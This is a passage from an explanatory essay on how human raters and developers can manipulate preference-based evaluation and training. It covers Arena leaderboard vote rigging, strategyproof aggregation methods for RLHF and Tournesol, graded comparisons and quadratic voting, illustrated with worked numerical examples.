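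They did not test these weights against strategic votes. Voting for a weak model to hurt a strong one should become less effective, because wins by weak models count for less. But supporters of a model near the top would have more influence when they voted for it directly.

Verifying voters makes manipulation more expensive without changing the ranking rule. The researchers who worked with Arena estimated that their attack would cost only about $440 if the site had no protection. If the site required logins and limited each account to, for example, 100 battles, the 45,000 battles needed to move a model from second to first would take 450 accounts. The researchers concede that someone with enough money could still hire real people to vote.

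Unusual votes are hard to identify. A statistical test caught simulated voters who picked randomly in battles that didn't include their target model, but missed those who followed the public ranking in such battles. Publishing slightly wrong scores and looking for voters who follow the errors could catch the second group, but this also makes the leaderboard less accurate for everyone.

Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted past results. When they threw out every vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, strategic voters could still raise their chosen model six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a much looser filter. Such filtering also removes honest votes for underdogs, which makes established models look stronger than they are.

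Fleisig and colleagues suggest limiting the effect of strategically chosen prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. A flood of Hungarian prompts could then affect only the Hungarian share of the score. But equal weights give each vote in a small group more influence. If 40 languages count equally, each has 2.5% of the total weight. In a language with only 20 honest votes, another 20 would control half of that, or 1.25% of the total. In an ordinary pool of 100,000 votes, the same 20 would make up 0.02%. An operator could avoid this by weighting each language by its share of real use, but would then have to decide whose use counts.

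### How Arena has responded

Both groups that studied vote rigging told Arena about it in 2024, before publishing. In a note included in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Arena's operator wrote that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and further tests to keep out bots.

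The best-known controversy since then concerned a developer rather than voters. In 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4, which ranked second. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users found that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style they had seen in battles. Meta had labelled the model experimental, and the votes for it may all have been honest.

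Arena's rules now address this kind of substitution. Its policy dated April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can be tested again. The current version of the policy keeps these rules but no longer mentions letting developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for the test.

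Developers may still test several variants anonymously before release. Singh and colleagues had called for a limit on the number of variants, The Decoder reported, but Arena treats scores from these tests as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. Hays and colleagues note that new votes remove the benefit of picking a variant that was merely lucky in private testing. But these votes don't stop a developer from releasing several near-identical models and benefiting from the luckiest one, and Arena's policy does not require developers to rank their own models in advance.

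According to the policy, Arena also reweights battles so that showing some models more often does not bias the scores. This corrects for the operator's choice of pairs but not for the voters' choice of prompts. Fleisig and colleagues know of no current leaderboard that protects against chosen prompts or the addition of unrelated models.

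## Fitting each rater separately and combining by a median: two designs

Arena fits one model to all votes, so a visitor who casts a hundred votes has roughly a hundred times the influence of a visitor who casts one. A developer can avoid this and still use pairwise comparisons by fitting a separate model to each rater's answers and then taking a median across the models. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose such a method for RLHF. Tournesol, a public platform where volunteers compare videos to decide which it should recommend more often, uses another.

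### Answering as if one wanted something else

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a rater values a response by a weighted sum of its features, and that the developer knows the features but not the weights. Each rater judges a fixed list of pairs. An honest rater's answers follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for his true weights. A strategic rater chooses false weights and answers as if they were his own, hoping that the trained chatbot's responses will score higher under his true weights.

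A rater can't go back and change answers he regrets. This rule is meant to keep lying separate from correcting one's own mistakes. But a rater who always names his favourite counts as misreporting in this model, because he overstates his weights.

Suppose a chatbot can give only two answers. The balanced answer scores 1/2 for detail and 1/2 for brevity, and the detailed answer scores 3/4 for detail and 0 for brevity. One rater cares only about detail and another only about brevity, each with a weight of 1. If a developer fits each rater's weights and adds them up, the balanced answer is worth 1 in total and the detailed one 3/4, so the developer picks the balanced answer. But if the first rater answers as if he disliked brevity as much as he likes detail, the balanced answer's total falls to 1/2 and the developer picks the detailed one. The first rater then gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, and the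 second gets 0 instead of 1/2.

The same lie can defeat a method that tries to do as well as possible by the worst-off rater. So fitting raters separately doesn't protect a developer who then averages the results, because the separate fits turn comparisons back into numbers, which a rater can exaggerate much as he would a rating.

### A feature nobody cares about

A rater can also overstate a feature that matters to no one, including himself. Suppose there are five raters and three features: accuracy, mentions of a particular bank, and bullet points. Four raters care only about accuracy and the fifth cares only about mentions of the bank, each with a weight of 1. The developer caps the overall size of each rater's weights at 4.

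One of the two available answers scores 0.990 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. The other scores 0.1 for mentioning the bank, 0.995 for bullet points and 0 for accuracy. If everyone is honest, the accurate answer wins by 3.96 to 0.1. If the fifth rater instead answers as if he gave bullet points a weight of 4, the bulleted answer wins by 3.98 to 3.96. He gains 0.1, and the true total value falls from 3.96 to 0.1.

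To do this, when two responses differ by one unit of bullet points, he picks the one with more about 98% of the time. An honest rater who doesn't care about bullet points would pick it half the time, so no single answer looks strange.

Making the bank mention even smaller can bring the remaining value as close to zero as we like, which is why Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the damage that one strategic rater can do as arbitrarily large. But the example works only if the honest raters' preferences are mild compared with the cap. If all four gave accuracy a weight of 4, the accurate answer's total would be 15.8 and the lie would fail.

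### Why strategyproofness can cost a factor of $k$

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total value in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

The proof turns an election into a training problem by giving each response its own feature and having every rater value his favourite at 1, his second choice at slightly less, and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must be a dictatorship or choose between only two responses. If only two responses can win, all the raters may consider both nearly worthless. Under a dictatorship, the dictator's favourite may be nearly worthless to the others, while his second choice is everyone else's favourite. With five raters, the dictator's favourite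 then has a total value of about 1, while his second choice would have a total value of about 5.

Choosing at random doesn't remove the problem. If five raters have different favourites but share a second choice, random dictatorship never elects that second choice, so it too can achieve about 1 instead of 5. Adding votes between fixed pairs of responses doesn't rule this out. If there are enough possible second choices, at least one of them will rarely win those votes, and it may be the one the raters share.

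Most sets of preferences are less awkward than this. In the running example, if a rating of 1 counts as zero points, A gets 24 points in total and B gets 20. Random dictatorship picks A 60% of the time, so it achieves 22.4 points on average, or 93% of the best total.

### The pessimistic median, step by step

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose gives up exact strategyproofness. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate. It has four steps:

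1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's answers alone, to estimate his weights.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that are reasonably consistent with his answers. The set is narrow for features that his pairs tested well and wide for the others.
3. Pick one member of each rater's set and take the median weight for each feature. Do this for every possible selection, and call the resulting set of medians $\mathcal{C}$.
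4. Judge each policy by its value under the least favourable weights in $\mathcal{C}$, and choose the policy that does best.

In symbols, where $\psi(x)$ lists the features of response $x$, the chosen policy is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta \in \mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[\theta \cdot \psi(x)\big]$$

The minimum makes the method pessimistic, so it avoids policies that look good only because nobody's answers tested them. In the example with five raters, if everyone's reported weights can be recovered exactly from the data, the weights on bullet points are 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their median is 0, so the accurate answer wins despite the lie.

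### When features move independently

The guarantee requires that the chatbot can reach any combination of average feature values within the features' ranges. With two features, the reachable combinations then form a rectangle, and with more they form a hyperrectangle.

When the weights are known exactly, the best policy under this condition pushes a feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. If the number of raters is odd and no weight is zero, the median has the same sign as most raters' weights. The method is then a separate majority vote on each feature, for more or less of it, and a rater cannot gain by voting for the direction he likes less. The impossibility proof doesn't apply, because in that proof the chatbot must choose among separate responses.

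The condition fails in many ordinary cases, including a choice between the balanced and the detailed answer. Suppose three raters' weights on detail and brevity are (1, 0.4), (3, 2) and (0, 1). Both median weights are 1, so the balanced answer wins by 1 to 0.75. The first rater slightly prefers the detailed answer, which he values at 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the balanced one. If he answers as if his weight on detail were 3, that median rises to 3 and the detailed answer wins by 2.25 to 2. The total value to the three raters, measured by their true weights, falls from 3.7 to 3.0.

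If the chatbot could combine the detail of one answer with the brevity of the other, none of the three would gain from lying. But real features such as detail and brevity conflict, and it isn't clear how a developer would choose features that don't.

### Two bounds

Let $d$ be the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons that each rater makes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with high probability

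$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss of average value} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*}\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if rater $i$'s pairs reveal little about some policy that the chatbot could adopt. The factor $\kappa^*$ is large if some rater's pairs reveal little about the best policy. Bounds on performance usually need data about the best policy alone, but a bound on lying also needs data about other policies, because a liar could push the chatbot towards almost any of them. The researchers also extend both bounds to tasks with several steps, where raters compare whole sequences of actions.

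The gain from lying comes from uncertainty about the raters' weights. Suppose there is one feature, length, which the chatbot can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Three raters have weights of 1, −1 and 0.2, and the data determine each weight to within 0.3. The median could then be anything from −0.1 to 0.5. Since its sign is uncertain, the pessimistic choice is a length of 0, which is worth nothing to the third rater. If he answers as if his weight were 1, the median must be at least 0.7, so the chatbot sets length to 1 and he gains 0.2. When two responses differ by one unit of length, he only has to pick the longer one 73% of the time instead of 55%.

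With a hundred times as many comparisons, the margin would shrink to 0.03 and an honest answer would get him the same result. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration is harmless. They show that a strategy never worse than any alternative must keep the sign of each weight. They also show that the bound on the loss still holds if raters follow such strategies.

Under the second bound, if the developer doubles the number of raters, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the last term from growing, so the total number of labels rises eightfold. The factor of $k$ remains even if all the raters have identical preferences.

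The term $\sqrt{d/k}$ depends on the preprint's claim that the median of the raters' weights approaches their average as more raters join. This is true if the weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters give length a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1. The average is −0.34, so short answers have the higher total value. But the median is 0.1 however many raters there are, so the chatbot gives long answers. With weights like these, adding raters or comparisons does not lead to the best policy, because the median follows the majority even when the minority has much stronger preferences, as in any majority vote.

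### A slider in place of a choice

Volunteers on Tournesol compare two videos by moving a slider towards the one they favour. *Tournesol* (2021) describes an early algorithm that learned each rater's scores and the global scores together by minimising a single loss. The paper already stressed the importance of strategyproof learning. Tournesol's documentation shows that the platform's current software has a separate scoring model for each user and a global model.

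Bradley–Terry handles only wins and losses, so the platform needs a more general model to fit a rater's scores. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* extends it to comparisons that take discrete or continuous values. Let $y$ be the slider's position, from −1 to 1, and $g$ the gap between the two videos' scores. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{yg}$ times a factor that doesn't depend on $g$. If the slider had only its two end positions, this would be the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with scores on a different scale.

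With the slider, a comparison again records how strongly a rater prefers one video. If every position is equally likely when two videos are equally good, a slider set halfway from the centre towards one video best fits a score gap of 1.8, and one set nine tenths of the way best fits a gap of 10. At the very end the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the developer has to add a penalty on large scores. The slider lets a rater exaggerate in a single comparison without reversing his true order, whereas with an ordinary choice between two items he can exaggerate only by answering more consistently over many comparisons.

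Fitting scores for each rater also lets a developer mix formats. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) presents a model that learns from ratings and comparisons together. The paper finds the combination useful when the scores of the top items matter most and the system directs comparisons towards those items.

### Putting raters on a common scale

Each Tournesol user compares only a small share of the videos, and users spread their scores differently. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Mehestan algorithm to deal with both problems. Coauthor Lê-Nguyên Hoang is affiliated with the Tournesol Association.

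They give an example in which all the raters agree about four videos. Half the raters scored the first three videos and the other half scored the last three, each group on its own scale. The last four rows show how Mehestan changes the scores.

| Scores | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| First group | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Second group | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
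| First group, stretched to 0–1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | – |
| Second group, stretched to 0–1 | – | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| First group, aligned | −1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | – |
| Second group, aligned | – | 1/6 | 5/6 | 7/6 |

Mehestan first stretches each rater's scores so that his lowest is 0 and his highest is 1. This isn't enough, because if the first group were slightly larger than the second, the medians at this stage would be 0, 1/3, 1 and 1, and the two best videos would tie. Allouah and colleagues prove that this kind of failure affects any reasonable method that rescales each rater's scores without using the others'.

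The algorithm therefore compares raters on the videos they share. The gap between videos 2 and 3 is 2/3 in both groups, so neither group's scores need more stretching. But the first group's scores for those videos are 1/3 higher. Each rater's scores shift by his average difference from the others, which moves each group halfway towards the other. The two groups' scores then agree, and the gaps between neighbouring videos have the correct ratio of 1 to 2 to 1.

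Because of the first step, a rater gains nothing by multiplying all his scores by the same factor. He can still exaggerate some gaps relative to others, for instance by rating one rival far below everything else.

### A median that starts from zero

The last step combines the aligned scores $x_i$ of each video. A mean or an ordinary median would be unsafe here, because many videos have few raters. If only one person has scored a video, both rules return whatever score he chose. Mehestan uses a regularised median, which for some chosen number $L$ is the value of $z$ that minimises

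$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_i |z - x_i|$$

Each rater pulls the result towards his own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is. The first term pulls the result back towards zero with a force of $z/L$. Unless the result lands exactly on someone's score, it equals $L(a - b)$, where $a$ is the number of raters with scores above it and $b$ is the number with scores below. Removing one rater changes the raters' total pull by at most 1, so it moves the result by at most $L$. A rater who stays but reverses his pull can move the result by at most $2L$.

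With $L$ at 0.1, a single rater who gives a new video 0.8 raises its score from 0 to only 0.1. Five such raters raise it to 0.5, and eight or more raise it to the full 0.8. The rule limits honest raters as much as dishonest ones, so a good video that few people have seen also stays near zero.

Taken alone, this step is one of Moulin's strategyproof rules. It takes the ordinary median of the real votes and a set of imaginary votes. There is one more imaginary vote than there are raters, and the imaginary votes are spaced $2L$ apart and centred on zero. With one rater and $L$ at 0.1, they are −0.1 and 0.1, so a real vote of 0.8 gives a median of 0.1. A rater who wants a video's final score to be close to his own opinion therefore has no reason to lie at this step, as long as his scale is fixed.

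His scale is not fixed, though, because his reports also help to align everyone's scores, and that step uses averages. Mehestan clips extreme values in those averages when there are few raters and uses an ordinary mean when there are enough. Even on a fixed scale, a rater who cares which video comes first can also gain by lying under a median. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether the whole procedure is strategyproof, but they prove that one rater's participation can't change any video's final score by more than $L$.

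### What the limit costs

To keep one rater's total influence within $L$, Mehestan has to use a limit of $L/7$ in each step. If $L$ is 0.1, a rater can move a score by only 1/70 in the last step, and an unrated video needs 56 raters to reach 0.8.

Allouah and colleagues also calculate how many raters per video are enough to recover a unanimous opinion exactly, provided that any two raters can be compared on at least two videos:

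$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest gap between true scores}}\right)^2$$

For the four videos in the table, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so the formula gives 1,280 raters per video when $L$ is 0.1. Halving $L$ doubles that number. If the two closest videos in a catalogue differ by 1% of the full range, the formula gives 800,000 raters per video with $L$ still at 0.1.

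A sufficient number may be far higher than the number needed in practice. The simulations used 150 raters and 300 items. Honest raters agreed on the items' true scores but used different scales, and in some runs they left out most items. Half of them never scored the best fifth of the items, and the other half never scored the worst fifth. Mehestan recovered the true scores well once raters scored enough items, while both the ordinary median and a median taken after stretching each rater's scores to 0–1 failed. But when raters scored very few items, Mehestan did worse than the median of stretched scores because too few raters had items in common.

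Setting $L$ to 0.1 lowered accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest. It helped considerably once the researchers added malicious raters, who could otherwise distort the alignment of scales. These raters scored every item, while honest raters scored about 8% of them.

But the malicious raters all submitted the same random scores. They had no favourite and did not adapt to the algorithm, so the simulation shows resistance to coordinated random scores more than to strategic raters. It also assumes that honest raters agree. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that when raters disagree, no method that limits each rater's influence can always recover a majority's preference.

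### What the rater wants, and who he is

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a rater wants the chatbot's answers to score well on his own weights, and they limit how much he can gain by lying. Their guarantee doesn't cover a troll who wants the chatbot to be bad for everyone. Mehestan's limit applies whatever the rater wants, but it doesn't give him a reason to be honest. If a score is close enough to a cutoff, he may have good reason to lie to move it by 0.1.

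Both designs need to know which answers came from the same person. Suppose three raters each compare ten pairs of responses that differ only in length. If each rater picks the longer response six times, longer responses win 18 of the 30 comparisons. They also win 18 if one rater picks them every time and the other two pick them four times each. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit is the same in both cases, but the median rater prefers long responses in the first and short ones in the second. Once a developer has removed the raters' identities, no later analysis of the totals can tell the two cases apart.

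Knowing which account gave each rating is not enough if one person has many accounts. With $L$ at 0.1, someone with twenty accounts can move a video's score by up to 2. With Kleine Buening and colleagues' median, twenty accounts would outvote nineteen honest raters on every feature. Allouah and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years. Tournesol's software therefore takes a list of pre-trusted accounts and a record of which users vouch for which others. It gives each user a trust score and a separate voting right for each video.

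Separate fits also need enough answers from each rater. A visitor who casts three votes on Arena reveals almost nothing about how he would rank its dozens of models, so an operator couldn't simply replace the pooled fit with a median over visitors. Tournesol avoids part of this problem by using a rater's scores only for the videos he has compared.

The operator has to know who gave which answer, but the public does not. Tournesol stores a privacy setting for each user and video. Publishing names would allow outside scrutiny but make vote trading easier, as in figure skating.

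## Formats that record intensity, and what a strong answer costs the rater

Medians and majority votes limit exaggeration by ignoring how strongly raters feel, but the strength of a preference is sometimes what a developer most needs to know. Suppose three of five raters prefer A to B by one point because it reads better. The other two prefer B by five points because they noticed that A leaves out a fee for early repayment. A wins by 3 votes to 2, although B's scores total seven points more than A's.

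Few rules can use the intensity of raters' preferences and remain strategyproof, so a developer who wants to record intensity has to consider what, if anything, stops raters from overstating it.

### Two wins that count the same

Comparisons can lose information about intensity even when there is only one set of preferences to satisfy. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of a developer choosing between two models. One corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, which is worth 100 to the developer. The other improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but the first is far more valuable.

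They prove that no training algorithm that uses only comparisons can always select the developer's preferred model. Their proof considers two developers who agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Both would supply the same comparisons, so any algorithm would give them the same model, and one of them would have preferred a different model.

Bradley–Terry scores do not show how strongly raters prefer a response, because the model infers strength from how often people choose it. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

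Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five labelers gave over 25,000 of these amounts for pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset, and reported that each pair took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better response. The researchers then changed the DPO loss so that the gap between two responses' implied rewards matches the stated amount as closely as possible.

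In their most direct test, labelers judged three prompts on which two models differed, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the model the labeler preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where training on the amounts matched the labeler's preference 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%.

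The gains from full training on the human data were smaller. The model trained on amounts picked the preferred response 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for ordinary DPO. Weighting each case by its stated amount widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, a large relative gain on a very low base. The model trained on amounts was worse at picking the response with the better style, as one would expect if it gave up small improvements for large ones.

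### A price that nobody pays

Whitfill and Slocum used amounts that the labelers stated but never paid, though they say in a footnote that collecting the money would be ideal. They also treat the labelers as a way of measuring the developer's own preference, so their theorem doesn't consider raters who want different results.

A strategic rater could exaggerate how much he would pay for an option if he never has to pay it. Suppose each point in the running example is worth a dollar. The honest amounts for having A instead of B are then $2, $1, $3, −$1 and −$1, which average $0.80 in A's favour. If rater 5 says he would pay $6 to have B instead, the average becomes $0.20 in B's favour. If he says $100, it becomes $19 in B's favour. A scale from 1 to 7 limits how much he can exaggerate.

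Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, to put different people on a common scale. As with Mehestan's rescaling, a rater then gains nothing by doubling every amount, but he can still inflate some of them. Suppose a rater's honest amounts for 100 pairs are all $1, half of them in each direction. If he raises one amount to $50, that pair counts about ten times as much as before, and his only penalty is that each of the others counts about a fifth as much.

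### "Much better" at no extra charge

Graded comparisons are a more common way to record intensity. To build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of more than 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA asked annotators whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Each answer took the annotator the same effort, including a brief written justification.

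A developer can use the grades in several ways, which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Meta's Llama 2 subtracted a margin $m$ from the winner's lead inside the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}} - m)$$

With a margin of 3 for the strongest grade, the winner has to be three units further ahead to reach the same loss as without a margin. Other developers multiply the loss by a weight, so that a strong preference counts as much as several weak ones. A third method turns each grade into a target probability, such as 95% for the strongest.

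The table applies these methods to A and B in the running example, using only the five comparisons between them. A gap of one point counts as "slightly better", two points as "better" and three as "much better". Raters 4 and 5 think B is slightly better but exaggerate by calling it much better.

| Use of the grades | A's lead, all honest | Rater 5 exaggerates | Raters 4 and 5 exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
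| Ignored | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Margins of 1, 2 and 3 | 1.46 | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| Weights of 1, 2 and 3 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Weights of 1, 3 and 10 | 1.95 | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| Targets of 75%, 85% and 95% | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Raters gain the most from exaggerating when the format uses weights, because a weight multiplies a rater's influence on the scores. Target probabilities work like numeric ratings that are averaged, with 5% and 95% as the ends of the scale.

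Raters 4 and 5 gain little from being able to report a margin. A label's pull on A's lead cannot exceed 1, however large the margin, and their honest labels already reach 92% of that limit because they disagree with the fitted order. The honest label from rater 2, who finds A slightly better, reaches only 39%. If he calls A much better, its lead rises from 1.46 to 2.08. In this example, reporting a margin mostly helps raters on the winning side. They can't change the winner, but they can make a chatbot that samples its answers give A more often.

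Filtering can reduce exaggeration, but it can also let a single rater get a comparison discarded. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements of each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and rounded their average. If there are only three judgements and two are "slightly better", the third rater can raise the result to "better" by answering "much better". The researchers dropped pairs on which the three remaining judgements were too far apart. So if the first two raters slightly prefer A, the third can get the pair dropped by answering that B is "better". Answering "neither response is valid" would also work, since one such answer was enough to remove a pair.

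Grades also vary for reasons other than strategy. Annotators from the vendor Scale AI, who judged English and coding tasks, mostly gave grades near "better", while those from another vendor, Translated, who judged multilingual tasks, gave more cautious answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. If the vendor is the reason, weighting by grade gives Scale AI's annotators more influence than Translated's.

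### What developers do with the grades

Most developers discard the grades, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that no way of using them has become standard. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less after scaling up. In 2025, Wang and colleagues weighted the loss by grade, citing earlier tests in which this worked better than a margin or the ordinary loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 1, 3 and 10, following a dataset in which GPT-4o, rather than a person, judged how much better one response was than the other.

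Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose such numbers by intuition. Their method instead learns from the data how large a gap in reward corresponds to each grade. The best version of their method came first in 7 of 12 combinations of training data, starting model and benchmark. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers shifted every label by one grade, because the learned cutoffs moved too.

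That should help if all raters exaggerate to a similar extent. But the cutoffs are the same for everyone, so they can't correct for exaggeration by B's supporters alone.

### Paying by the square

Making raters pay for strong answers doesn't always reveal how strongly they feel. Suppose a rater has to pay a dollar for every dollar he says an improvement is worth, and each dollar he names moves the result by the same amount. He should name as much as he can if that movement is worth more than a dollar to him, and nothing if it is worth less.

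Quadratic voting solves this by charging $v^2$ for $v$ votes for or against a proposal, so each additional vote costs more than the last. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) describes the original version, in which people pay real or artificial money, and the organisers share it among the participants or use it to fund the project. Surveys usually give everyone a fixed budget of credits to divide among several questions.

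Suppose a rater has 100 credits for four questions, about a drug dose, a mortgage, a tax form and a poem. He values each vote on the drug dose at 4 units, each vote on the mortgage or the tax form at 2, and each vote on the poem at 1. His best allocation is 8, 4, 4 and 2 votes, which uses 8² + 4² + 4² + 2² = 100 credits and is worth 50 units to him. If he exaggerates by putting all his credits on the drug dose, he gets only 10 votes, worth 40 units.

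In general, if a vote on question $k$ is worth $u_k$ and the budget is $B$, the best number of votes is

$$v_k = u_k\sqrt{\frac{B}{\sum_j u_j^2}}$$

The votes are proportional to the values the designer wants to learn. If every vote took one credit, he would do best to put all 100 credits on the drug dose.

Dividing each rater's stated payments by their standard deviation has almost the same effect. If the payments average about zero, the squares of the rescaled amounts always add up to about the number of pairs. Each rater therefore has a nearly fixed budget, and doubling an answer's influence uses four times as much of it.

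Quadratic voting would also let the minority in the opening example protect itself. If the three raters who slightly prefer A each buy one vote for it, and the other two each buy five for B, B wins 10 to 3. But this works only if the three have something else to spend their credits on. If everyone has a fixed budget of 100 credits and there is only one question, they can all spend the full amount on it, and A wins 30 to 20.

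### Surveys with a budget

Quarfoot and colleagues compared quadratic voting with a Likert survey, in which people choose from a row of labelled answers. They asked registered US voters about ten policy proposals. Of those who finished, 1,095 used a seven-point scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor", and 1,048 had 100 credits to spend on votes. Another 1,055 used the scale first and then the credits.

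The researchers counted an end point of the Likert scale, or three or more votes under quadratic voting, as a strong answer. Among people who used both methods, 13.1% gave strong answers to at least eight proposals on the Likert survey, compared with 7.2% under quadratic voting. Quadratic voters changed their answers about five times on average, compared with once for Likert respondents.

The votes also separated people whom the Likert scale had grouped together. About 42% of those at the top of the scale asked for information on how to take action on the issue. Under quadratic voting, that share was lower among people who bought three votes for a proposal and higher among those who bought more.

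However, respondents give up nothing by asking for information. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, used more demanding tests. They randomly assigned 3,551 US adults to a Likert survey, a Likert survey that also asked how important each issue was, or quadratic voting with 100 credits for ten issues. Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to give to groups campaigning on gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them could write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, or reduce a gift to someone whose politics they disliked.

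Quadratic votes predicted the donations significantly better than Likert answers did. For the later tasks, the estimated relationship between answers and behaviour was at least twice as strong, though the smaller sample makes those estimates less certain. Adding the question about importance did not significantly improve on the Likert survey.

Cavaillé and colleagues attribute the difference partly to partisanship. A Democrat who cares little about abortion may say he strongly supports abortion rights because that is what Democrats are supposed to say. He gives up nothing by doing this on a Likert scale, but with a budget of credits, he has fewer left for the issues he does care about.

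Eliciting preferences better than a Likert survey seems to require both a budget and a quadratic price for votes. In preliminary results from a separate experiment, the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) found that neither a budget with a constant price per vote nor quadratic prices without a budget did better than the survey.

None of these surveys was used to decide anything, so respondents had no outcome to influence. The experiments show that a budget discourages people from calling everything important, but they don't test what people would do if their votes counted.

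### What a budget leaves open

When votes do count, a rater should consider where they are likely to change the result. If the rater with four questions thinks the drug-dose question is already settled, he should spend nothing on it and buy about 6.7, 6.7 and 3.3 votes on the others. Anyone reading his votes would conclude that he doesn't care about the drug dose, even though that question matters most to him.

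Raters can also get around the rising price by colluding. Suppose one rater cares only about the drug dose and another only about the mortgage. Acting alone, each buys 10 votes on his own question. If they agree to split their credits evenly between the two questions, each can buy 7 votes on each question for a total of 98 credits, so each question gets 14 votes instead of 10. Like the vote trades that the skating authorities tried to prevent, this deal depends on trust, since either rater could accept the other's votes and still spend all his credits on his own question.

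Fake accounts are even more effective. Someone who splits 100 credits equally among four accounts can buy 5 votes with each, or 20 in total, instead of the 10 that a single account could buy. If every new account comes with its own 100 credits, four accounts can buy 40 votes.

People may also have motives that the theory leaves out. Kaplow and Kominers (2016) point out in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* that much of the theory assumes everyone takes part. In practice only some people do, and Kaplow and Kominers think it plausible that voters' reasons for taking part also affect how they vote. For example, someone who votes to express an opinion might spend heavily on a question they have no chance of influencing.

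Quadratic voting is also harder to use. Cavaillé and colleagues' respondents had to watch a 90-second explanation, and 6% dropped out, compared with 1% for the other methods. Quarfoot and colleagues found no such difference in completion rates, but their quadratic voters took 30 seconds longer to vote and rated the experience 7.9 out of 10, against 8.5 for the Likert survey. Surprisingly few of them cast zero votes on a given proposal. The researchers suspect that some people spent leftover credits on issues they were neutral about, which would make indifference look like a mild preference.

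### When the top answer has to be true

Raters may also avoid giving a strong answer because it would feel dishonest. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, analysed an experiment on an online labour market where clients hire freelancers. For 90 days, the platform added a question to the private part of its feedback form and randomly varied the wording. More than 66,000 clients submitted feedback.

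One group rated the freelancer from 0 to 5, and 80.6% of its ratings were 5s. Another group answered the same question with phrases from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!" Others compared the freelancer with their expectations, or with people they had hired before, in which case the top answer was "Best Freelancer I've Hired". On each of these verbal scales, at most 35.8% of responses were the top answer.

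The verbal answers were also more informative. Clients who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired" later rehired that freelancer at 1.56 times the average rate, compared with 1.18 times for those who gave a 5. Average ratings on the new scales did not rise noticeably during the experiment, but clients who rated many freelancers became more generous, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings.

Most of these clients probably weren't trying to change a freelancer's ranking. Garg and Johari cite evidence that fear of retaliation by sellers and social pressure both inflate ratings on such platforms, and that five stars has come to mean only acceptable. So a client who gives five stars for mediocre work doesn't feel he is lying. But it would be plainly false to call the same freelancer the best he has ever hired, and Garg and Johari suggest that people are uncomfortable saying something plainly false.

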